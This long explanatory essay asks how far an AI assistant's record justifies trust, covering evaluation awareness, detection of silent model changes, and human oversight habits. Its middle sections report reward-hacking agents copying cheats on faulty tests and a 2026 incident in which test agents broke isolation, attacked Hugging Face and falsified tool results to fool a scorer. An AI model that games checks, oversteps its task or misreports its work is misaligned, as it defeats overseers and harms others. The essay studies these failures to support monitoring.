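The most direct remedy is to draw the tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic.

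The researchers later checked their forecasts against the measured behaviour of the released models. On average, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 1.75. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, but they did better on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for using a web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as coming from a search, which was forecast to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

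Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so the researchers also tried a public set from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, but the method still seems useful for an independent check. However, sampling from real use can miss very rare failures. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

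The expense assistant's owner can do something similar whenever the vendor offers a new model. She can give it each day's claims without connecting it to the payment system, and compare its decisions with the old assistant's. This tests the new model on the usual crumpled photographs and under real deadlines. She has to keep the payment tools looking normal, because an assistant that gets an error message every time it tries to pay is not working under the conditions of use.

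She can also vary the conditions. She could run the same claims with and without a line about testing to see whether her assistant reacts to it, and make up some New Year trips to test a trigger that she would otherwise not meet until January. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in real use, and found that improving performance on those tests led to safer behaviour after release.

Realistic tests may be impossible for the most serious failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI models. A model could reasonably infer that such a scenario may be a test, however well the evaluators disguise it.

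The remaining evidence is about how the model works inside. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple program reading a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users.

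These methods could expose a trigger that ordinary tests never set off, but they need accurate probes. In Srivastava's analysis, a probe that identifies the model's internal state correctly 60% of the time needs 16 times as many samples as one that is right 90% of the time. The methods also need access to the model's internals, so the owner would have to rely on the vendor or an outside auditor. A cruder option is for the owner to limit what the assistant can pay without a person's approval, which works whatever the trigger is.

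### When one agent's cheating spreads to others

A record can also mislead if the system built it while working alone but will later work in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this question with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault.

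When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents of the same kind in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Even with an empty file, a third of the team agents cheated in the first round. Vaid found that the cause was one line in the teams' instructions, which stated that the system would accept any code that passed the tests the agents could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given this line, while team agents with an empty file cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

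Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file copied it. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, particularly before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

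Cheating also carried over to a second problem within the same conversation, at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but none of the agents cheated on their second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But that may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

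Suppose ten copies of the expense assistant share a log of recent decisions. On an awkward kind of claim, each copy has a 1% chance of bending the travel policy if it hasn't seen another copy do so. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten does, whether or not they influence each other, so the owner can't tell from a clean first day whether they do. Once one copy bends the policy, about eight of the other nine will follow if they imitate each other as Vaid's agents did, whereas if their errors are independent, the others are no more likely to bend it than before.

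Something similar happened outside a controlled experiment in July 2026, when some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

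Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. The investigators doubt that even a long-running agent could have achieved the same results alone. The group succeeded partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A record of each agent working separately would have been poor evidence of what they would do together.

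The 90% figure does not measure how AI agents behave in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and those that found the messages were often already looking for a way to cheat. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI models to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and they warn that these models made mistakes. Still, the case shows that contact between agents can turn one failure into hundreds. Incidents of this kind have also affected judgements about other systems. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". In its August 2026 Risk Report, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

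Some agents also tampered with the evidence, deliberately falsifying tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. To guard against this, the expense assistant's owner should count its successes from the bank's records, which the assistant can't edit. If several copies will share a log, she should also build up their record with the log switched on and plant a few bad approvals in it.

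## How hosted models change without notice

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime or composite. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and they took the drop as confirmation. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 50% to 76%.

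GPT-4's answers had also changed in form. When prompted to think step by step, it wrote about 640 characters per answer in March but only about four in June, the length of "[No]". The June version called almost every number composite.

GPT-4 became better at writing programs between March and June, although its results at first suggested a decline. The share of its programs that ran as submitted and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, ignoring the prompt's instruction to return only code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

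*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, argued that readers were confusing capability with behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in months of expensive initial training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Later fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly, and affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. The first version of the study had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that neither was checking for divisors. They also objected that the first version of the study had not tested whether the code was correct once the formatting was removed.

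The revised study includes 500 composites, and the 84% and 51% come from this balanced set. This addresses the objection about always answering "prime", but the 84% may still not reflect much arithmetic. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about two-thirds of the composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. The match could be a coincidence, but one of the March answers is consistent with this shortcut, because GPT-4 wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The critics may have seen no skill at all because they had left out composites with small factors.

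The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less to someone whose software depends on the model. If the expense assistant starts writing "€48.00" where the payment program expects "48.00", payments will fail no matter how well the assistant reads receipts. Misra, a developer interviewed in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, described coming to trust a certain behaviour that then changed without his knowledge.

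However, the 2023 study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately. It showed that two models called GPT-4 could behave very differently, but it did not show that a model had changed behind a fixed name. Someone would have to test the same endpoint over time to detect such a change.

### Detecting a change from outside

Sampled outputs vary even when a model stays the same, so a different answer is not enough to show that the model has changed. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 7% of answers differed between two runs of the June version, while 27% differed between the March and June versions. Detecting a change therefore requires testing whether groups of outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

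One way to detect a change in a model is to compare samples of its text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of short texts, such as fictional reviews and news stories. They measured features of each text, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, and used a statistical test to compare their distributions in two samples. These simple features were enough to tell models apart.

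*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours. It converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the new replies are from an earlier set. To judge whether the distance could be due to chance, it pools the two sets and splits them at random many times. If the randomly split groups almost never differ as much as the original sets, the endpoint has probably changed. The monitor accumulates this evidence over successive comparisons until there is enough to pass a threshold.

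In controlled tests, the monitor detected these changes at the next check: a new model family, a new version, different serving software, and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save money). It needed 18 hourly checks to detect a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

A second approach needs only one token of output. Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply, and these carry more information than the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the letter "x" and record the logarithms of these probabilities for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate slightly even if the model hasn't changed, so the method compares each token's average value between two periods and uses the same kind of random splitting to judge the difference.

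Almost any training affects all of a model's weights, so even an unrelated prompt like "x" can reveal the change. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares text. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

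The third approach works without them, by looking for inputs where two tokens are nearly tied for first place. With two tokens whose scores differ by $d$, the softmax formula gives the higher one a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose the two tokens have equal scores, so each comes out half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to about 50.25%, but at a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. Near zero temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore turn an even split into the same answer almost every time.

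Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, find such inputs by sending many one-token inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They sample up to five of these inputs 50 times each to establish a baseline, and later sample each one three times to check whether the split has changed. If an input splits evenly between two answers, three samples will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five inputs at once only about one time in 1,000. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and variations in server load make them common enough that about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints had at least one suitable input.

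This method needs a temperature near zero, which the newest Claude models and GPT-6 Astra don't allow. It also needs the first token the model produces, which some providers hide when the model reasons before answering. Where either is unavailable, comparing samples of text may be the only option.

### How long a record lasts before a likely change

In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent an hourly request to each of 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged only large and unusual shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

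Many endpoints were in the study for only part of the period, so the total comes to 42.8 years of observation across all of them, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at a constant rate $r$, the chance that an endpoint stays the same for $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$, and the chance of a change reaches 50% after $0.69/r$ years. The rates varied widely between providers:

| Provider | Years observed | Changes | Changes per year | Time until a change is 50% likely |
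|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 4 months |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 4 months |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 10 months |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 10 months |
| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 23 months |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| All ten | 42.8 | 37 | 0.86 | 10 months |

At the average rate, the expense assistant's endpoint would have a 7% chance of changing during the month it takes to process 300 claims. Collecting 3,000 claims would take ten months, and the chance that the endpoint stayed the same throughout would be 49%. If the assistant's owner needed 15,000 claims, as she would if each missed error cost $25,000, she would have about a 3% chance of collecting them all before the endpoint changed.

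OpenAI's endpoints had no observed changes in 6.9 years, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they never change. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.43 changes per year, so an average of one change every two years and four months is still plausible.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A host can still change the version, the precision or the serving software of these models, even though the weights are public. Most of the monitoring was of open-weight models, so they would have had most of the changes even if both kinds of model changed equally often. If we count the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure as closed models and the rest as open-weight, the rates are about 0.3 changes per year for closed models and 1.1 for open-weight models. The rate for closed models is very uncertain because it is based on only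 three changes.

The true rates could be higher, because the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and probably missed small changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 2026 study using near-tied inputs found eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. It covered mostly cheap endpoints for a short time, so this rate isn't evidence that changes have become more frequent.

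Hosts of the same model can also differ a lot in stability. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2. The version hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one at nearly every check. An owner who used DeepInfra would have struggled to tell which system her track record was for.

### Different doesn't mean worse

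A detected change can have many causes. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm about the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. At Chutes, one change in the 2025 study was probably only an adjustment to how the endpoint displayed tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same. But a change in the 2026 study matched an announcement by the host Together AI that it would send requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer model with twice as many parameters.

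The owner would want to respond very differently to these cases, but the detectors can't distinguish them. They also can't show whether the assistant now makes more mistakes, since a new model might well read receipts better than the old one. The most sensitive methods can flag changes too small to affect any of her claims.

A model's answers may change a lot with only a modest effect on its accuracy. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, 12% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June 2023, but its accuracy fell only from 87% to 82% because it corrected some old mistakes while making new ones. The owner would miss many of these changes if she compared only the accuracy figures, and she might think the model had become much worse if she only counted changed answers.

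To find out whether a change matters, she has to test the new system on claims with known answers. The results can also help her decide how much of the old record still counts. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using a cheap detector to trigger this kind of fuller investigation.

### Three bugs in the servers

In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, replied that it was hard to see how this could have happened. He said the company loaded the same frozen model file onto tens of thousands of identical servers, with the same software and temperature, so the model had no way to drift.

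In August and September 2025 there was. Anthropic deploys Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and three bugs in the surrounding infrastructure lowered the quality of its answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists them:

| Bug | Models affected | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
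| A wrong setting on Google chips corrupted token generation | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler error affected how servers selected the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The dates in the top row come from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident page the company updated during its investigation. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing bug first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. That share increased from August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A bug that affects a small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If 1% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 36 has a 30% chance of being affected.

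Anthropic opened its public incident in early September, about a month after the routing bug began. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted that its evaluations had not captured the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The three bugs had different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Detailed reports from users eventually helped Anthropic isolate the bugs.

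An outside detector could easily have missed the bug in its first weeks too. If it sent one request an hour while 0.8% of requests were affected, it would have an 18% chance of encountering the bug on a given day, and one odd reading out of 24 would barely move the average. The methods are much better at finding a change that affects every request than one that affects a few.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or the time of day. Even if that is true, customers still received faulty answers.

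### Three changes around an unchanged model

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again complained that it had got worse. This time, Anthropic traced the problem to the harness. The models had not changed, and the API, through which programmers send requests directly to a model, was unaffected.

The first change, the lower default reasoning effort, lasted from March 4 to April 7. The second, introduced on March 26 to save time and money, made Claude Code clear the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. This should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so the model kept working without its earlier reasoning for the choices it had made. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. It harmed the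 quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

Anthropic didn't say what share of requests was affected. It explained that each change reached a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign that the instruction about length did harm. One test showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time.

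Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. The bug was rare in the uses Anthropic tested but common in his, so Anthropic's clean test results were poor evidence about his work. The expense assistant's owner would have a similar problem if she left one session open all week while the vendor tested each claim in a new one.

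LeadDev reports that one user, Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and concluded that Claude had shifted from reading files before acting to editing them straight away. Anthropic mostly credited people who had submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with finding the problems. But it explained the problems only after weeks of complaints, and Fortune (2026) reports that some users had cancelled their subscriptions by then.

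Complaints alone are not a reliable sign that a model has changed. Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In 2023, sceptics suggested that people thought GPT-4 was getting worse because they noticed more of its limitations with use. Laurenzo's files were more useful than a general impression because they showed what the system had done before and after the change. The owner should keep similar records of her assistant's inputs, outputs and settings, since she can't collect them retrospectively once she becomes suspicious.

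### Pinned versions and change notices

The simplest precaution is to pin a version by choosing one of the provider's snapshots. If a company had pinned the March version of GPT-4, the June update would not have broken its programs. But at the time, OpenAI maintained such versions for only a few months and then required developers to switch to newer ones.

Pinning a model also leaves the rest of the system free to change. It wouldn't have prevented the server bugs of 2025, because the affected customers were already using the right model. It also wouldn't have prevented the changes to Claude Code in 2026, though staying on an older release of the tool might have avoided some of them. Three times in 2025, changes to the instructions in the harness reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents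 and a bad update for the third.

The owner could go further by downloading an open-weight model and running it on her own machines. Nobody could then change it without her knowledge, but she would have to pay for the hardware and maintain the serving software, which can have its own bugs. She would also get the provider's improvements only if she installed them herself.

Notices of changes are quick to read, but they are often incomplete or late. Together AI announced its replacement of the Mistral model in a public changelog, so a customer who didn't check it would have missed the change. Early notices may also contain little detail. Eight minutes after OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on October 27, the notice listed the model and three affected services, but its only description of the problem was that the company was investigating a potential issue.

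Even a vague or late notice can be useful if the owner has recorded when each claim went through. If her assistant had used Sonnet 4 in 2025, she could have rechecked the claims from August 5 to September 4, starting with those from the final week.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

Since the owner can't rely on notices, she might choose 100 old claims with known answers and run them through the assistant every week. This would cost about a dollar, and the marking could be automatic. She would then have to decide how many errors should worry her.

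*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a form of change-point detection, a branch of statistics concerned with noticing a shift quickly without raising too many false alarms. Suppose the assistant normally gets 0.1% of these claims wrong, at random. The owner could raise an alarm after one error in a week's test, or only after two:

| Errors needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average tests until an alarm if the error rate rises to 1% | If it rises to 5% |
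|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 weeks | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Two | 4 years | 3.8 | 1.0 |

Both rules catch a serious decline at the first or second test. Waiting for two errors saves her from investigating about five false alarms a year, but she would catch a smaller decline about two weeks later on average. In just under four weeks, the assistant would process about 260 real claims and get two or three of them wrong, which is tolerable at $250 each. A company that loses $25,000 per error should probably investigate after the first test error.

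Small declines are much harder to detect when an agent already fails often. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a project, prompted by the bugs of 2025, that tests Claude Code every day on a fixed set of programming tasks. If an agent succeeds on about 60% of such tasks, reliably detecting a drop of three percentage points could take as many as 4,300 attempts before the change and 4,300 after it. At 50 tasks a day, each set of attempts would take about 12 weeks. Rerunning the same tasks somewhat reduces the number of attempts needed, but the instruction that harmed Claude Code was in place for only four days.

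Long tests also cost more than short ones. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The owner could run one of the cheap detectors every hour, if her provider allows it, and save the larger test for when something seems to have changed.

Her weekly test has to go through the same harness as real claims. In spring 2026, a test that sent claims directly to the model would have shown nothing wrong, because the API was unaffected. If the assistant normally works in one long session, some of the test claims should be checked that way too. She should also spread the test over different days and hours, since a fault may affect only some servers or become much more common for a short time, as the routing bug did.

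A fixed set eventually goes out of date. Claims from before the Budapest office opened can't show whether the assistant has become worse at Hungarian bills, and an answer key based on last year's travel policy will produce false errors. A developer might also train a model on a public test, or a provider might recognise the monitoring requests and treat them differently. Her own claims are less exposed to these risks than a published benchmark.

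To cover new kinds of claim, she can keep checking a random tenth of live claims. At 300 claims a month, that is only 30 checks, so if the error rate rose to 5%, she would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one error within a month. The weekly test would almost certainly detect the increase sooner, but only if the new errors affected the kinds of claim it includes.

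## How people extend trust and whether a record can justify it

Weekly tests and spot checks work only if somebody keeps doing them, and after months without an error they can start to seem like a waste of time. Several recent studies have measured how people supervise AI systems as they gain experience with them.

### What experienced users check

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. By default, users must approve every action, but they can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

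Anthropic's explanation is that beginners inspect each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, some people may have just changed a default that didn't suit them. People who distrusted the tool may also have given up long before their 750th session. Many interruptions also didn't involve catching a mistake. About a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study didn't measure how many errors people missed.

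Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether 36 people would miss errors while using a coding agent for Python tasks. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a visible failure, and sometimes a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

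A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows its reviewer. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants' trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and they checked fewer intermediate results in the second half of the session. They were also tired and rushing to finish, so trust may not be why they checked less. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the assumption that people check less as they trust more, and suggests that recent errors and other cues affect reliance more than stable attitudes do.

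If recent errors keep people alert, reviewers who have just seen 300 correctly decided claims are less likely to spot a mistake in the next one. The owner could plant a few wrong decisions among the claims she sends to her reviewers. If they missed some, she would have to raise her upper bound on the error rate to allow for real errors they may also have missed.

### What people infer from a success

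In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks.

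For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. A small language model trained to predict people's reactions put the chance that someone would revise an estimate at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People also made some reasonable inferences that turned out wrong. For example, they became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after it solved an economics problem, but the model then got the arithmetic wrong.

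A better model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may use it for all their mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual performance. GPT-4 ranked first for users who would give a model a question at 50% confidence and last for users who required 99%. The differences at 99% were tiny, though, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the other seven between 0.381 and 0.392. Each belief was also based on only one observed answer, whereas the owner has seen 300.

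More experience doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to ChatGPT, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The problems came in two colours:

| Problems | Human success rate | AI success rate |
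|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to use the AI only for green problems. But when the AI had a name and a chatty, human-like style, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both colours, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The mistake was fairly minor, since choosing the AI for everything would lose about one success out of 14 over the final ten problems of each colour.

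The same habit can make people trust a system too little. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents answers that were equally useless but misunderstood the question in more or less strange ways. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more understandable ones.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but didn't find one. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, getting one, three or five wrong, then bid for the chance to use it and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Errors on easy diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected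 the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, its value to them would have fallen much more, from 45 cents to 25. They may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, which would explain low bids but not why the bids varied so little.

### Advice after a run of right answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how a track record affects reliance. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser built a good or bad record over the first four discussions, then disagreed with the participant in the fifth.

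In one experiment, the fifth question was the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95% on average. The adviser, a language model, argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of participants it persuaded:

| Adviser's first four answers | Participants learned the right answers | Participants didn't |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

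People relied much more on the adviser that had been right when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had always been wrong at least as readily as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance).

The people in the top left of the table may have behaved reasonably. In the first experiment, participants had got only 49% of the original questions right, so it made sense to defer to an adviser with four right answers out of four. After such a record, false advice persuaded 23 out of 24 of them. They went wrong because the researchers had instructed the adviser to switch from true answers to false ones after the fourth, and participants couldn't see that the fifth case was different.

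People also started out with a lot of trust. In the last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in their first discussion, before it had any record, and 90% after it had given four right answers. A fairer comparison, which matched how often the advice was true, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably increases trust. For human advisers, the same comparison showed a change from 50% to 51%.

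The researchers had told these models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to invent facts, which an expense assistant normally wouldn't do. But once the owner stops checking, she no longer gets feedback, so her confidence could stay high no matter how well the assistant performs.

### Can reliability justify belief?

Suppose the owner keeps checking, and the assistant keeps getting claims right. She still can't follow how the model reaches a decision, and philosophers disagree about whether she can be justified in believing its output.

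In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified even if it comes from an epistemically opaque process, as long as the process is reliable. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't have access to all the steps of its justification and can't survey them. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán gives a working definition: a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it.

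The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes three kinds: how well people have built and maintained the system, whether it draws on established science or expert assessment, and whether the communities that use it have come to accept its results. This evidence would include the owner's record, her accountant's opinion and the vendor's testing.

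One argument for reliabilism is that understanding a system doesn't make its outputs correct. Durán considers an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. He argues that if transparency were enough, someone who could see how the algorithm worked would be justified in believing its labels even though it was unreliable. Similarly, the owner could have a clear explanation of every expense decision and still not know how many were wrong.

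Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in 2021. They argued that reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result, but that acting on it raises further ethical questions. The owner likewise has to consider how serious an error would be and who would suffer from it, as well as how likely it is.

Under the reliabilist definition, two people whose assistants have identical records may not be equally justified in believing the outputs. Suppose one assistant has a 2% error rate but got through 300 claims without a mistake by luck, while the other is reliable. If 2% is too high to count as reliable, only the second assistant's owner is justified. Reliabilists accept this awkward consequence because they think justification depends on the process, not on what the believer can tell about it. But an owner still needs a way to find out which kind of assistant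 she has.

To do that, she has to decide which past cases count. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose claim 301 is a Hungarian restaurant bill. The assistant has been right on all 300 past claims, including all eight foreign claims and the only Hungarian restaurant bill. The 95% upper bounds on the error rate are 1%, 31% and 95% respectively, and all three describe the process that will decide claim 301.

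A reliabilist can reply that which class of claims is relevant depends on the decision. If the owner is choosing a policy for all claims and the mix is stable, the whole record is relevant. If she is deciding whether to check this particular bill, she should use the narrower classes, because she has reason to think such bills are harder. This works well for policies, but for the single bill it leaves her with very little evidence unless she uses evidence from similar claims, and she can't tell from her record which claims are similar. Durán counts expert competence as evidence of reliability, so the judgement of the owner's accountant could help identify them.

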